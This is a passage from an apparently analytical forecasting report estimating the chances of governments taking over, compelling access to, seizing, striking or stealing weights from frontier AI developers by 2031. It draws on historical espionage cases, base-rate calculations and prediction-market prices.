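Better security would slow the companies down. Rosen said it would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company's original 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, including against theft, once a model gained certain abilities. By 2026 the company doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. An unofficial summary of version 3 links this doubt to RAND's finding about SL5. The SL5 Task Force and the Intelligence Security Lab are now working on designs that developers could adopt.

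If these assessments are right, whether a leading state steals model weights in the next few years depends more on how much it wants them than on whether it is able to steal them.

### Bombs, centrifuges and chips

States have stolen other strategic secrets for at least 80 years, and some of those thefts now have reliable dates. The cases most similar to stealing model weights involve designs or data that the thief could copy without taking the original.

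| What the state obtained | Theft began | Victim first suspected it | Public learned of it | Years until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb research, through Klaus Fuchs, for the Soviet Union | 1941 | 1949 | 1950 | 9 |
| Atomic bomb research, through Theodore Hall, for the Soviet Union | 1944 | 1950 | 1996 | 52 |
| Western weapons and chip technology, through a large KGB programme | About 1970 | 1981 | 1985 | 15 |
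| Centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, through A. Q. Khan, for Pakistan | 1974 | 1975 | 1979 | 5 |
| Information on the American W88 nuclear warhead, for China | By 1988 | 1995 | 1999 | 11 |
| Data from the Dutch chipmaker NXP, through hackers with suspected links to China | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 | 6 |

The victim learned of the theft after a median of between six and seven years, and the public after a median of ten. Some of the dates are approximate, and experts still dispute how much China learned about the W88 and how it got the information.

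In four of the six cases, the victim had not noticed the theft and learned of it from the thief's side. American codebreakers found evidence against Fuchs and Hall in Soviet telegrams. A KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave France documents about the technology programme, and the CIA obtained a Chinese document that described the W88. A developer's monitoring should detect theft better than the Manhattan Project's did, but if it fails, the theft may stay hidden until somebody defects or an agency reads the thief's messages.

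FBI agents questioned Hall in 1951, but the government could not use the telegrams in court without revealing that it could read them, so it never charged him. The public learned his name only after the government released the telegrams in the 1990s. Few people had heard of another atomic spy, George Koval, until President Vladimir Putin honoured him in 2007, more than 60 years after Koval had worked on the project.

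The Manhattan Project was a secret military programme with guards, censors and its own counter-intelligence staff. The Soviet spies Fuchs, Hall and Koval evaded this security because they had legitimate jobs there. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were also a serious danger to AI developers, which have far less power than the project did to investigate or restrict their employees.

Stolen weights would be useful much sooner than a stolen bomb design. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, but the Soviets needed four more years to produce the plutonium and test a close copy. American aircraft detected radioactive dust from the test within days. A state with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once, and no evidence comparable to the dust would reveal it.

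### Correcting for undetected thefts

Let d be the fraction of thefts that become public within the period a forecaster is studying. If N thefts happen, about d × N of them become public. A forecaster who knows of k thefts can turn this round to estimate the true number:

N ≈ k/d.

Three publicly known thefts would imply about six in all if half of thefts become public, and about 15 if one in five does. The estimate is very sensitive to the share that becomes public, which nobody can measure directly.

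The older cases suggest a d of roughly 0.17, since only one of the six, Khan's, became public within about five years. The true fraction is probably lower because the table can't include thefts that are still secret. But Ding's case became public in less than two years, and modern companies keep better records than wartime laboratories did. A d of 0.5 therefore seems optimistic for a professional operation, and 0.2 more realistic.

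Governments could raise d. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government regularly interview developers' employees, run a hotline for warnings and place inspectors inside the companies. These measures would give officials a way to learn of a theft even if the developer did not report it, though the officials might also keep it secret.

The formula fails for frontier weights because the known count is zero. The result is then zero whatever the disclosure rate, even if only one theft in a thousand ever becomes public. With no known cases, it is better to ask how likely it is that N thefts would all have stayed secret. If each theft has the same independent chance d of becoming public, that probability is (1 − d)^N.

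| Thefts that really happened | Chance that none is public if d = 0.2 | Chance that none is public if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 51% | 13% |
| 5 | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.1% |

If each theft has a 20% chance of becoming public (d = 0.2), three thefts would all stay secret about half the time. If that chance is 50% (d = 0.5), five thefts would all stay secret only about 3% of the time, so the lack of public cases would be hard to explain.

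A lack of public cases also lowers a forecast less when d is low. Under the earlier prior of one event in ten years, five years without a public case lower the estimated yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 6.7% if any theft would certainly have come to light. If d is 0.5, those five years count as only about two and a half years without a theft, and the estimate falls to about 8%. If d is 0.2, they count as one year and the estimate stays near 9%, which implies about a one in three chance of a theft over the next five years.

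### A rate for weight theft

We can also estimate the rate from what an attacker would have to do. A state would have to make frontier weights one of its few top priorities for the year, then obtain a complete copy while the model is still at the frontier. In the central case below, we put the chance of the first step at 30% a year, because these operations compete with military and diplomatic targets. We put the chance that the state then succeeds at 40%, which gives 12% a year overall. The low case uses 10% and 30%, and the high case uses 60% for both. All of these inputs are guesses based on RAND's judgement and the developers' present security.

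A forecast of publicly confirmed thefts should use a lower rate than a forecast of all thefts. If thefts happen at a yearly rate r and a fraction d of them are publicly confirmed, the yearly rate of publicly confirmed thefts is d × r.

| Case | Yearly rate | Theft by the end of 2031 | Public by then if d = 0.2 | Public by then if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 14% | 3% | 7% |
| Central | 12% | 45% | 11% | 26% |
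| High | 36% | 83% | 30% | 59% |

The lower value of d is probably better for the public question. Thefts spread evenly over five years would have an average of two and a half years to become public, and none of the six older cases did so that quickly.

The record so far can't rule out even the high case. If the chance of a theft had been 36% a year for the past five years, and each theft had a 20% chance of becoming public (d = 0.2), there would still be a 70% chance that we'd have seen no public thefts.

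The rate may also change before 2031. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to automate much of its hacking. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. Such tools let a service attempt more thefts with the same staff, although developers can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. The rate would fall if developers reached SL4, but a state that believed AI was about to decide the military balance might give the weights top priority every year.

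## Combining the rates into a forecast

The yearly rates for the six events are based on different kinds of historical evidence, and some already include corrections that others lack. This forecast first makes the rates comparable for 2027 to 2030, a period chosen because most published forecasts of nationalisation end in or around 2030. It then extends them to the end of 2031, the deadline in the event definitions.

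Each estimate starts from a rate derived earlier. Four multipliers adjust it for the properties of the asset, recent cases, legal and other barriers, and rising stakes. A multiplier of 1 means either that the evidence points both ways or that the starting rate already includes the correction. The multipliers are our own illustrative judgements, and nobody has tested them. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the estimate.

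### The multipliers

| Event | Starting rate per year | Asset | Recent cases | Barriers | Stakes | Adjusted rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home takeover (United States) | 0.25% | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75% |
| Compelled access (United States) | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 6% |
| Host-state taking (five exposed hosts) | 10.5% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 3.15% |
| Armed capture | 0.63% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.69% |
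| Armed strike on any data centre | 40% | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Armed strike on a frontier training site in the United States or China | 0.88% | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.33%, plus 0.1% for a war over Taiwan |
| Weight theft | 12% | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 12% |

The forecast for a domestic takeover starts from the middle of the range that American peacetime history suggested, 0.1% to 0.4% a year. The properties of the asset roughly cancel out, since a takeover is less attractive when researchers can leave but easier when a few firms own most of what the government would want.

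Recent cases double the rate. Washington had five disputes or negotiations with frontier developers in 2026, and it has become used to intervening in companies. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for steering the economy. According to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*, Pentagon officials discussed using it in November to make Nvidia's board reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

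The Pentagon denied that these discussions took place. The Daily Beast's *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete's Wild Plan* cites a specialist who thought the Act did not support this use. The barriers multiplier is below 1 because of such legal doubts and the 1952 steel ruling. The cost of compensation has also risen. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, nearly as much as the defence budget the administration wanted.

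The multiplier of 2 for rising stakes reflects how much more a government now has to gain or fear from these models. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing, but it alarmed cryptographers. The same day, Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training runs and releases. Such authority could make a takeover less likely by giving officials a milder option, so the multiplier is no higher than 2.

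The starting rate for compelled access combines one open threat in two years with a guess that one in ten such threats leads to an order, so it already reflects recent cases and legal doubts. Threats may become more common. In October, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, a senior defence official promised to use export controls and other executive tools against uncooperative developers. But developers that give way early make an order unnecessary, so the forecast is only a fifth higher than the starting rate.

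This estimate leaves out the possibility that Congress will pass a law requiring every developer to let government testers use its models. Such a law would arguably meet the definition of compelled access, and Amodei has proposed something close to it, with mandatory audits and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. If Congress has a one in four chance of passing such a law by the end of 2030, the chance of compelled access over the four years rises from 21% to 41%.

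The rates for host governments are per country, so a worldwide forecast needs a number of hosts. Five is a guess at how many countries have large foreign-owned AI data centres and a risk like that of past resource producers. At 2.1% each, their combined risk starts at 10.5% a year. Dependence on American chips halves this, as before. A further factor of 0.6 allows for Venezuela's large share of the past cases and the decline in expropriations after 2010. Rising stakes make no difference here, because as computing becomes more valuable, so do the future chip supplies a host would lose by seizing it.

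Higher stakes also barely change the estimate for armed capture. Wars fought mainly for compute account for 0.05 of the 0.63 percentage points, so doubling that share raises the total by 8%, rounded up to a tenth in the table.

Known strikes on data centres occurred in two of the past six years, 2022 and 2026. This gives a one in three chance each year, equivalent to a continuous rate of about 0.4 a year. The multiplier of 1.5 reflects the recent exchange between Russia and Ukraine and Iran's threat to resume its attacks. For frontier training sites, the starting rate comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and is cut to a quarter to account for the fear of nuclear retaliation.

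The upward and downward adjustments to the rate of weight theft cancel out. Developers will probably improve their security by 2030, but AI tools let spies attempt more thefts, and the models will be worth more to a thief.

### The forecast for 2027–2030

The exponential formula turns the adjusted rates into the chance of at least one event.

| Event | Chance in 2027–2030 | Range | Chance by the end of 2031 |
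|---|---|---|---|
| Home takeover (United States) | 3.0% | 0.4–10% | 3.7% |
| Compelled access (United States) | 21% | 8–33% | 26% |
| Host-state taking | 12% | 3–34% | 15% |
| Armed capture | 2.7% | 0.6–10% | 3.4% |
| Armed strike on any data centre | 91% | 55–96% | 95% |
| Armed strike on a frontier training site | 1.7% | 0.4–6% | 2.1% |
| Weight theft, including secret cases | 38% | 11–76% | 45% |

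The ranges come from varying the assumed rates and aren't confidence intervals. For compelled access, armed capture, strikes on frontier sites and weight theft, they use the low and high rates from the earlier sections. For home takeover, the low figure is the lowest historical rate, unadjusted, and the high figure assumes that one dispute in a hundred ends in a takeover. For host governments, the range runs from the adjusted rate for utilities to the undiscounted resource rate. For strikes on any data centre, the low figure halves the starting rate, which might be right if the wars in Ukraine and the Gulf ended permanently, and the high figure doubles it.

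The first two rows exclude China, where officials can get what they want without acquiring shares or issuing a public order.

### Which choices matter most

A forecaster who accepted all the reasoning above but preferred another reference class, or another prior, could get very different answers.

| Event | Main estimate | A choice that lowers it | A choice that raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home takeover | 3.0% | Peacetime takeovers without the doubtful cases: 1.2% | Laplace's rule with five quiet years: 40% |
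| Compelled access | 21% | A prior of one event in 100 years, then two quiet years: 3.8% | The Jeffreys prior, then two quiet years: 40% |
| Host-state taking | 12% | Utilities: 3.0% | All industries: 25% |
| Armed capture | 2.7% | Taiwan treated as an average country: 1.4% | The Atlantic Council's survey read as a 50% chance in ten years: 11% |
| Weight theft | 38% | A prior of one event in ten years, allowing for secrecy: 29% | Laplace's rule, allowing for secrecy: 67% |

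The choice of history matters most for home takeover. Using the short record of AI developers instead of American history raises the estimate 13-fold, while the four multipliers together only triple it. Debating which history to use is therefore more useful than debating whether the multiplier for recent disputes should be 2 or 3.

Even a forecast based only on American history depends heavily on a guess about how often AI would be the target. The starting rate treats AI as one of ten vital industries, and so assumes it would be the target of one in ten takeovers. Someone who thinks AI now matters as much as all the others combined would use one in two, which gives a 14% chance of a home takeover by the end of 2030.

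The chance of an armed strike depends heavily on which sites count, so several figures could fairly be reported as "the risk of attacks on data centres". The chance is 91% for any data centre. For AI data centres of at least 10 MW anywhere, it is 21% or 39%, depending on whether Yandex's Kaluga site counts as a past case. For a frontier training site in the United States or China, it is 1.7%.

### When one crisis causes several events

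The forecast so far treats each event separately, but the same shock could cause several. A war over Taiwan would put its chip plants within reach of Chinese troops. It would also cut off most of the supply of new chips. The US government would then have more reason to commandeer compute, and governments hosting foreign-owned computing sites would have less to lose by seizing them.

A sudden leap in AI capability might persuade the US government to take over a developer and the Chinese government to make theft or sabotage a top priority, without making military seizure of a data centre any more likely.

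A simple way to handle this is to estimate the probability of each event in a calm scenario and in a crisis scenario, then weight the estimates by how likely each scenario is. Suppose the chance of a crisis by the end of 2030 is 10%. About four percentage points come from the earlier estimate of a 1% chance per year that Taiwan is invaded, and the other six are a guess at the chance of a leap in AI capabilities that frightens governments. The probabilities within each scenario are also guesses, chosen so that the weighted averages match the main forecast.

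| Event | Calm (90%) | Crisis (10%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home takeover | 1% | 21% | 3.0% |
| Compelled access | 16% | 66% | 21% |
| Host-state taking | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Armed capture | 1% | 18% | 2.7% |
| Armed strike on a frontier training site | 1% | 8% | 1.7% |
| Weight theft | 36% | 56% | 38% |

Multiplying the two averages gives a 0.08% chance that both a home takeover and an armed capture happen, or about 1 in 1,200. That would be right only if the two had no common cause. With the scenarios, the calculation is

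0.9 × 1% × 1% + 0.1 × 21% × 18% = 0.39%,

or about 1 in 260. Nearly all of it comes from the crisis.

The chance that at least one of the three rarest events happens (home takeover, armed capture or a strike on a frontier site) falls slightly, from 7.2% if they are independent to 6.7% with the scenarios, because these events cluster in the same few futures. A government or company preparing for one seizure at a time would therefore underestimate how bad the worst cases could be, even if its overall estimate of the risk was about right.

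Under these scenarios, news of one event should also change the forecasts for the others. If an army captured a chip plant, the chance that the world was in the crisis scenario would rise from 10% to 67%, and the chance of a home takeover from 3% to 14%. Discovering a weight theft would change these estimates much less, since thefts are fairly likely even in calm years.

Some events make others less likely, and the table does not include this effect. A government that had taken over a developer would no longer need to order it to hand over a model, and might guard the weights better. An army would gain less from seizing a data centre that missiles had already destroyed.

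### What prediction markets and experts expect

Published forecasts of a takeover are mostly far higher than 3%. The exchange Kalshi offers a contract that pays one dollar if the US government takes "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030. The price was 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026), and Octagon AI later recorded 40%. But traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, so little more than $400 was at stake. In April the price dropped nine points and regained them two days later, with no known cause.

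The wording is also much broader than a domestic takeover. The company can be a tiny start-up, the control can last a day, and the summary of the rules doesn't exclude cases where the owners agreed.

Forecasting platforms that don't use real money give similar numbers. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) puts "hard" nationalisation of any frontier company at 40% and "soft" at 75%, based on two forecasters. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* shows a Manifold question at 65%, without resolution criteria. The same question was at 42% in a February 2025 list on Manifold.

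Other Manifold questions each cover a single company. *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* requires dominant, though not necessarily complete, control, and its price jumped 15 points when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* uses the same wording. *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* is stricter. It excludes ordinary regulation but would count a power to override the company's leaders on releasing its models.

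The closest expert forecast to this one is in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, who ran a workshop with six professional forecasters and five specialists in American AI policy. The participants gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build AIR-10, the workshop's name for an advanced kind of AI, assuming that it would first be developed in the United States by 2035. Their 90% confidence intervals averaged 11% to 61%. The policy specialists put the chance at 40%, and the forecasters put it at 28%.

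Most of the 34% is for outcomes that would not be seizures. The participants gave 14% to a government-led consortium, 9% to a single private contractor and 4% to a government laboratory. They gave only 4% to a nationalised company and 3% to legal compulsion of a private one. The 4% for nationalisation is close to this report's 3% for a home takeover, though the two figures cover different periods, and the workshop would not have counted a takeover that failed to produce the first AIR-10.

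These shares may help explain Kalshi's price of 40%. If traders count every kind of government-led project as "operational control", and the same 4 in 34 are nationalisations, that price implies about a 5% chance of a takeover without consent. Nobody knows how the traders read the contract, so this explanation is only plausible.

The Manifold market *Will SpaceX be nationalized during Trump's second term?* resolves to yes only if the government gains a majority stake in SpaceX or full control of it by 20 January 2029.

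| Question | Forecast | Date | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of any AI company or project before 2030 (Octagon AI) | 40% | June 2026 | 419 contracts |
| "Hard" nationalisation of any frontier company before 2030 (Metaculus) | 40% | Opened December 2024 | 2 forecasters |
| Top US laboratory nationalised by 2030 (CoinRithm) | 65% | June 2026 | 39 forecasters |
| Control of OpenAI or its technology before 2030 (Manifold) | 37% | November 2024 | 67 traders, about 11,000 in play money |
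| Control of Anthropic or its technology before 2030 (Manifold) | 22% | September 2024 | 7 traders, 910 in play money |
| Functional control of Anthropic by the end of 2027 (Manifold) | 14% | April 2026 | 4 traders, 150 in play money |
| SpaceX nationalised by January 2029 (Manifold) | 11%, 6%, then 4% | August 2025, December 2025, July 2026 | 22 traders in December 2025 |

The SpaceX price is weak evidence, even though the same group now owns xAI and is therefore a frontier developer. Traders are betting small sums of play money, and they may have been thinking mostly about rockets, satellites and Elon Musk's relations with the president, and hardly about AI. Part of the fall from 11% in August 2025 to 4% in July 2026 also reflects the shorter time left. With a constant monthly risk, the chance would have shrunk to about 8%, because only 30 of the 41 months remained. Only the further drop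 from 8% to 4% could reflect a change of opinion, and with so few traders it may be noise.

Forecasts for individual companies show that Metaculus and Manifold forecasters differ on how closely the companies' risks are linked. Metaculus gives OpenAI a 12% chance of hard nationalisation, Anthropic and xAI 11% each, Google DeepMind 3% and other firms 16%. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one nationalisation would be 43%, close to Metaculus's own forecast of 40%. Manifold's equivalent prices, which range from 19% to 39%, would imply 80% under the same assumption, but its traders put the chance at only 47%. They seem to expect one decision to cover several companies, which is more plausible because a law or an emergency would seldom concern only one laboratory.

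Prices in prediction markets on government shareholdings can move sharply after public statements. According to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*, the price of a contract on the government taking a stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18% to 64% in three days, after statements by politicians and the company's chief executive. In an interview with TIME that autumn, Trump still said only that he "might" take stakes. Kalshi's terms for such contracts count a stake that crosses the threshold at any moment, even if the government sells it the next day.

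Markets did better on how much the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would hurt the company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that Anthropic's expected value at its stock-market listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the supply-chain announcement, then recovered within days. By May, investors valued the company far above either figure. Traders also gave the designation only a 28% chance of surviving, and the results of that forecast were mixed because one of the two designations is still in force.

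Forecasts of the other events are much rarer. The related questions on Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* include one about the theft of AI-related intellectual property from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind before 2026, priced at 6%. That covers much more than weights, but a market can pay out only on thefts that people know about. InGame explains that American rules for event contracts single out those involving war or gaming, which may discourage exchanges from offering contracts on armed capture or strikes.

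### Signs that should change the estimates

| Event | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Home takeover | Congress restores the power to requisition property; a developer's share sale fails and it asks for federal loans; one developer gets far ahead and refuses a military demand | A law gives officials milder controls that they are content to use; courts block attempts to control a single company |
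| Compelled access | An order under the Defense Production Act on terms the developer has rejected; release licences that require access to weights or computing | Congress lets the Act lapse or limits it; several developers offer the armed forces equally good models |
| Host-state taking | A new law lets the host buy a majority of "strategic" computing; Washington stops chip deliveries; the last planned delivery arrives | The owner agrees further stages with the host; chips start to need a licence that the owner controls |
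| Armed capture | Landing ships, fuel and medical supplies gather opposite Taiwan; companies build large sites near disputed borders | Troops return to their bases; chip production moves out of Taiwan |
| Armed strike | Officials name particular sites as targets; fighting resumes in the Gulf; leaders start to describe a rival's AI project as intolerable | A ceasefire in Ukraine; Washington and Beijing agree which AI activities would provoke sabotage |
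| Weight theft | A developer finds unexplained copying; a defector describes a stolen model; a state makes AI its top target for spies | Outside testers confirm that developers have reached SL4 |

Schneier and Sanders propose nationalising AI developers that fail, which makes the financial signs more important than they look. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026, so a market collapse could make a rescue possible within months.

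A warning sign should move the forecast less if it often appears when nothing follows. Suppose an unusual build-up of ships and supplies would precede 80% of invasions of Taiwan and also appear in 2% of years without one. If the chance of invasion that year was otherwise 1%, seeing the build-up raises it to 29%. But if large exercises cause similar build-ups in 10% of years without an invasion, seeing one raises the chance to only about 7%. Threats against companies are more like the second case, because officials make many that lead to nothing.

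Unpublished rules are harder to use in a forecast. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a new system under which the Trump administration in effect licenses AI models. By mid-October, the administration had not released the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. If the framework requires developers to hand over weights or compute, compelled access may already have happened.

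### Common mistakes

Counting one case under two events makes seizures look more common than they are. Someone might record the June export order as compelled access because it was binding, and again as a brief home takeover because officials controlled a release, although it meets neither definition. The error shows up when a list has more entries than there were government decisions. Only an act that meets two definitions, such as a capture that ends in demolition, should count towards both rates.

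Threats also get counted as seizures, particularly when they are dramatic. After Huang resigned, Trump telephoned a meeting of Nvidia's board to press for his return, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Even if the reports about the Defense Production Act are right, the government issued no order and took no shares. Comparing what the state held before and after shows the error. The same comparison helps with real uses of the Act. In January 2024, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, the Biden administration used it to make developers report their safety tests, which gave officials information but not the models.

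Other forecasters make the opposite mistake and assume that nothing has happened when nothing is reported. Tucker (2026) writes in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures in August 2026, so the public record of their dealings is incomplete. These forecasters might, for example, lower every estimate by the same amount after a quiet year. But a quiet year should lower the estimate for domestic takeovers much more than the one for weight theft, because the public would hear of almost any takeover in the United States.

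Forecasters can also count the same opinion several times. The traders behind a market price and the experts in a survey may all have read the same essay, as the jump in the OpenAI price after *Situational Awareness* suggests. Averaging the price, the survey and the essay's own forecast then gives too much weight to one person's argument. When a new forecast agrees with earlier ones, it's worth checking whether it uses any case or calculation that they didn't.
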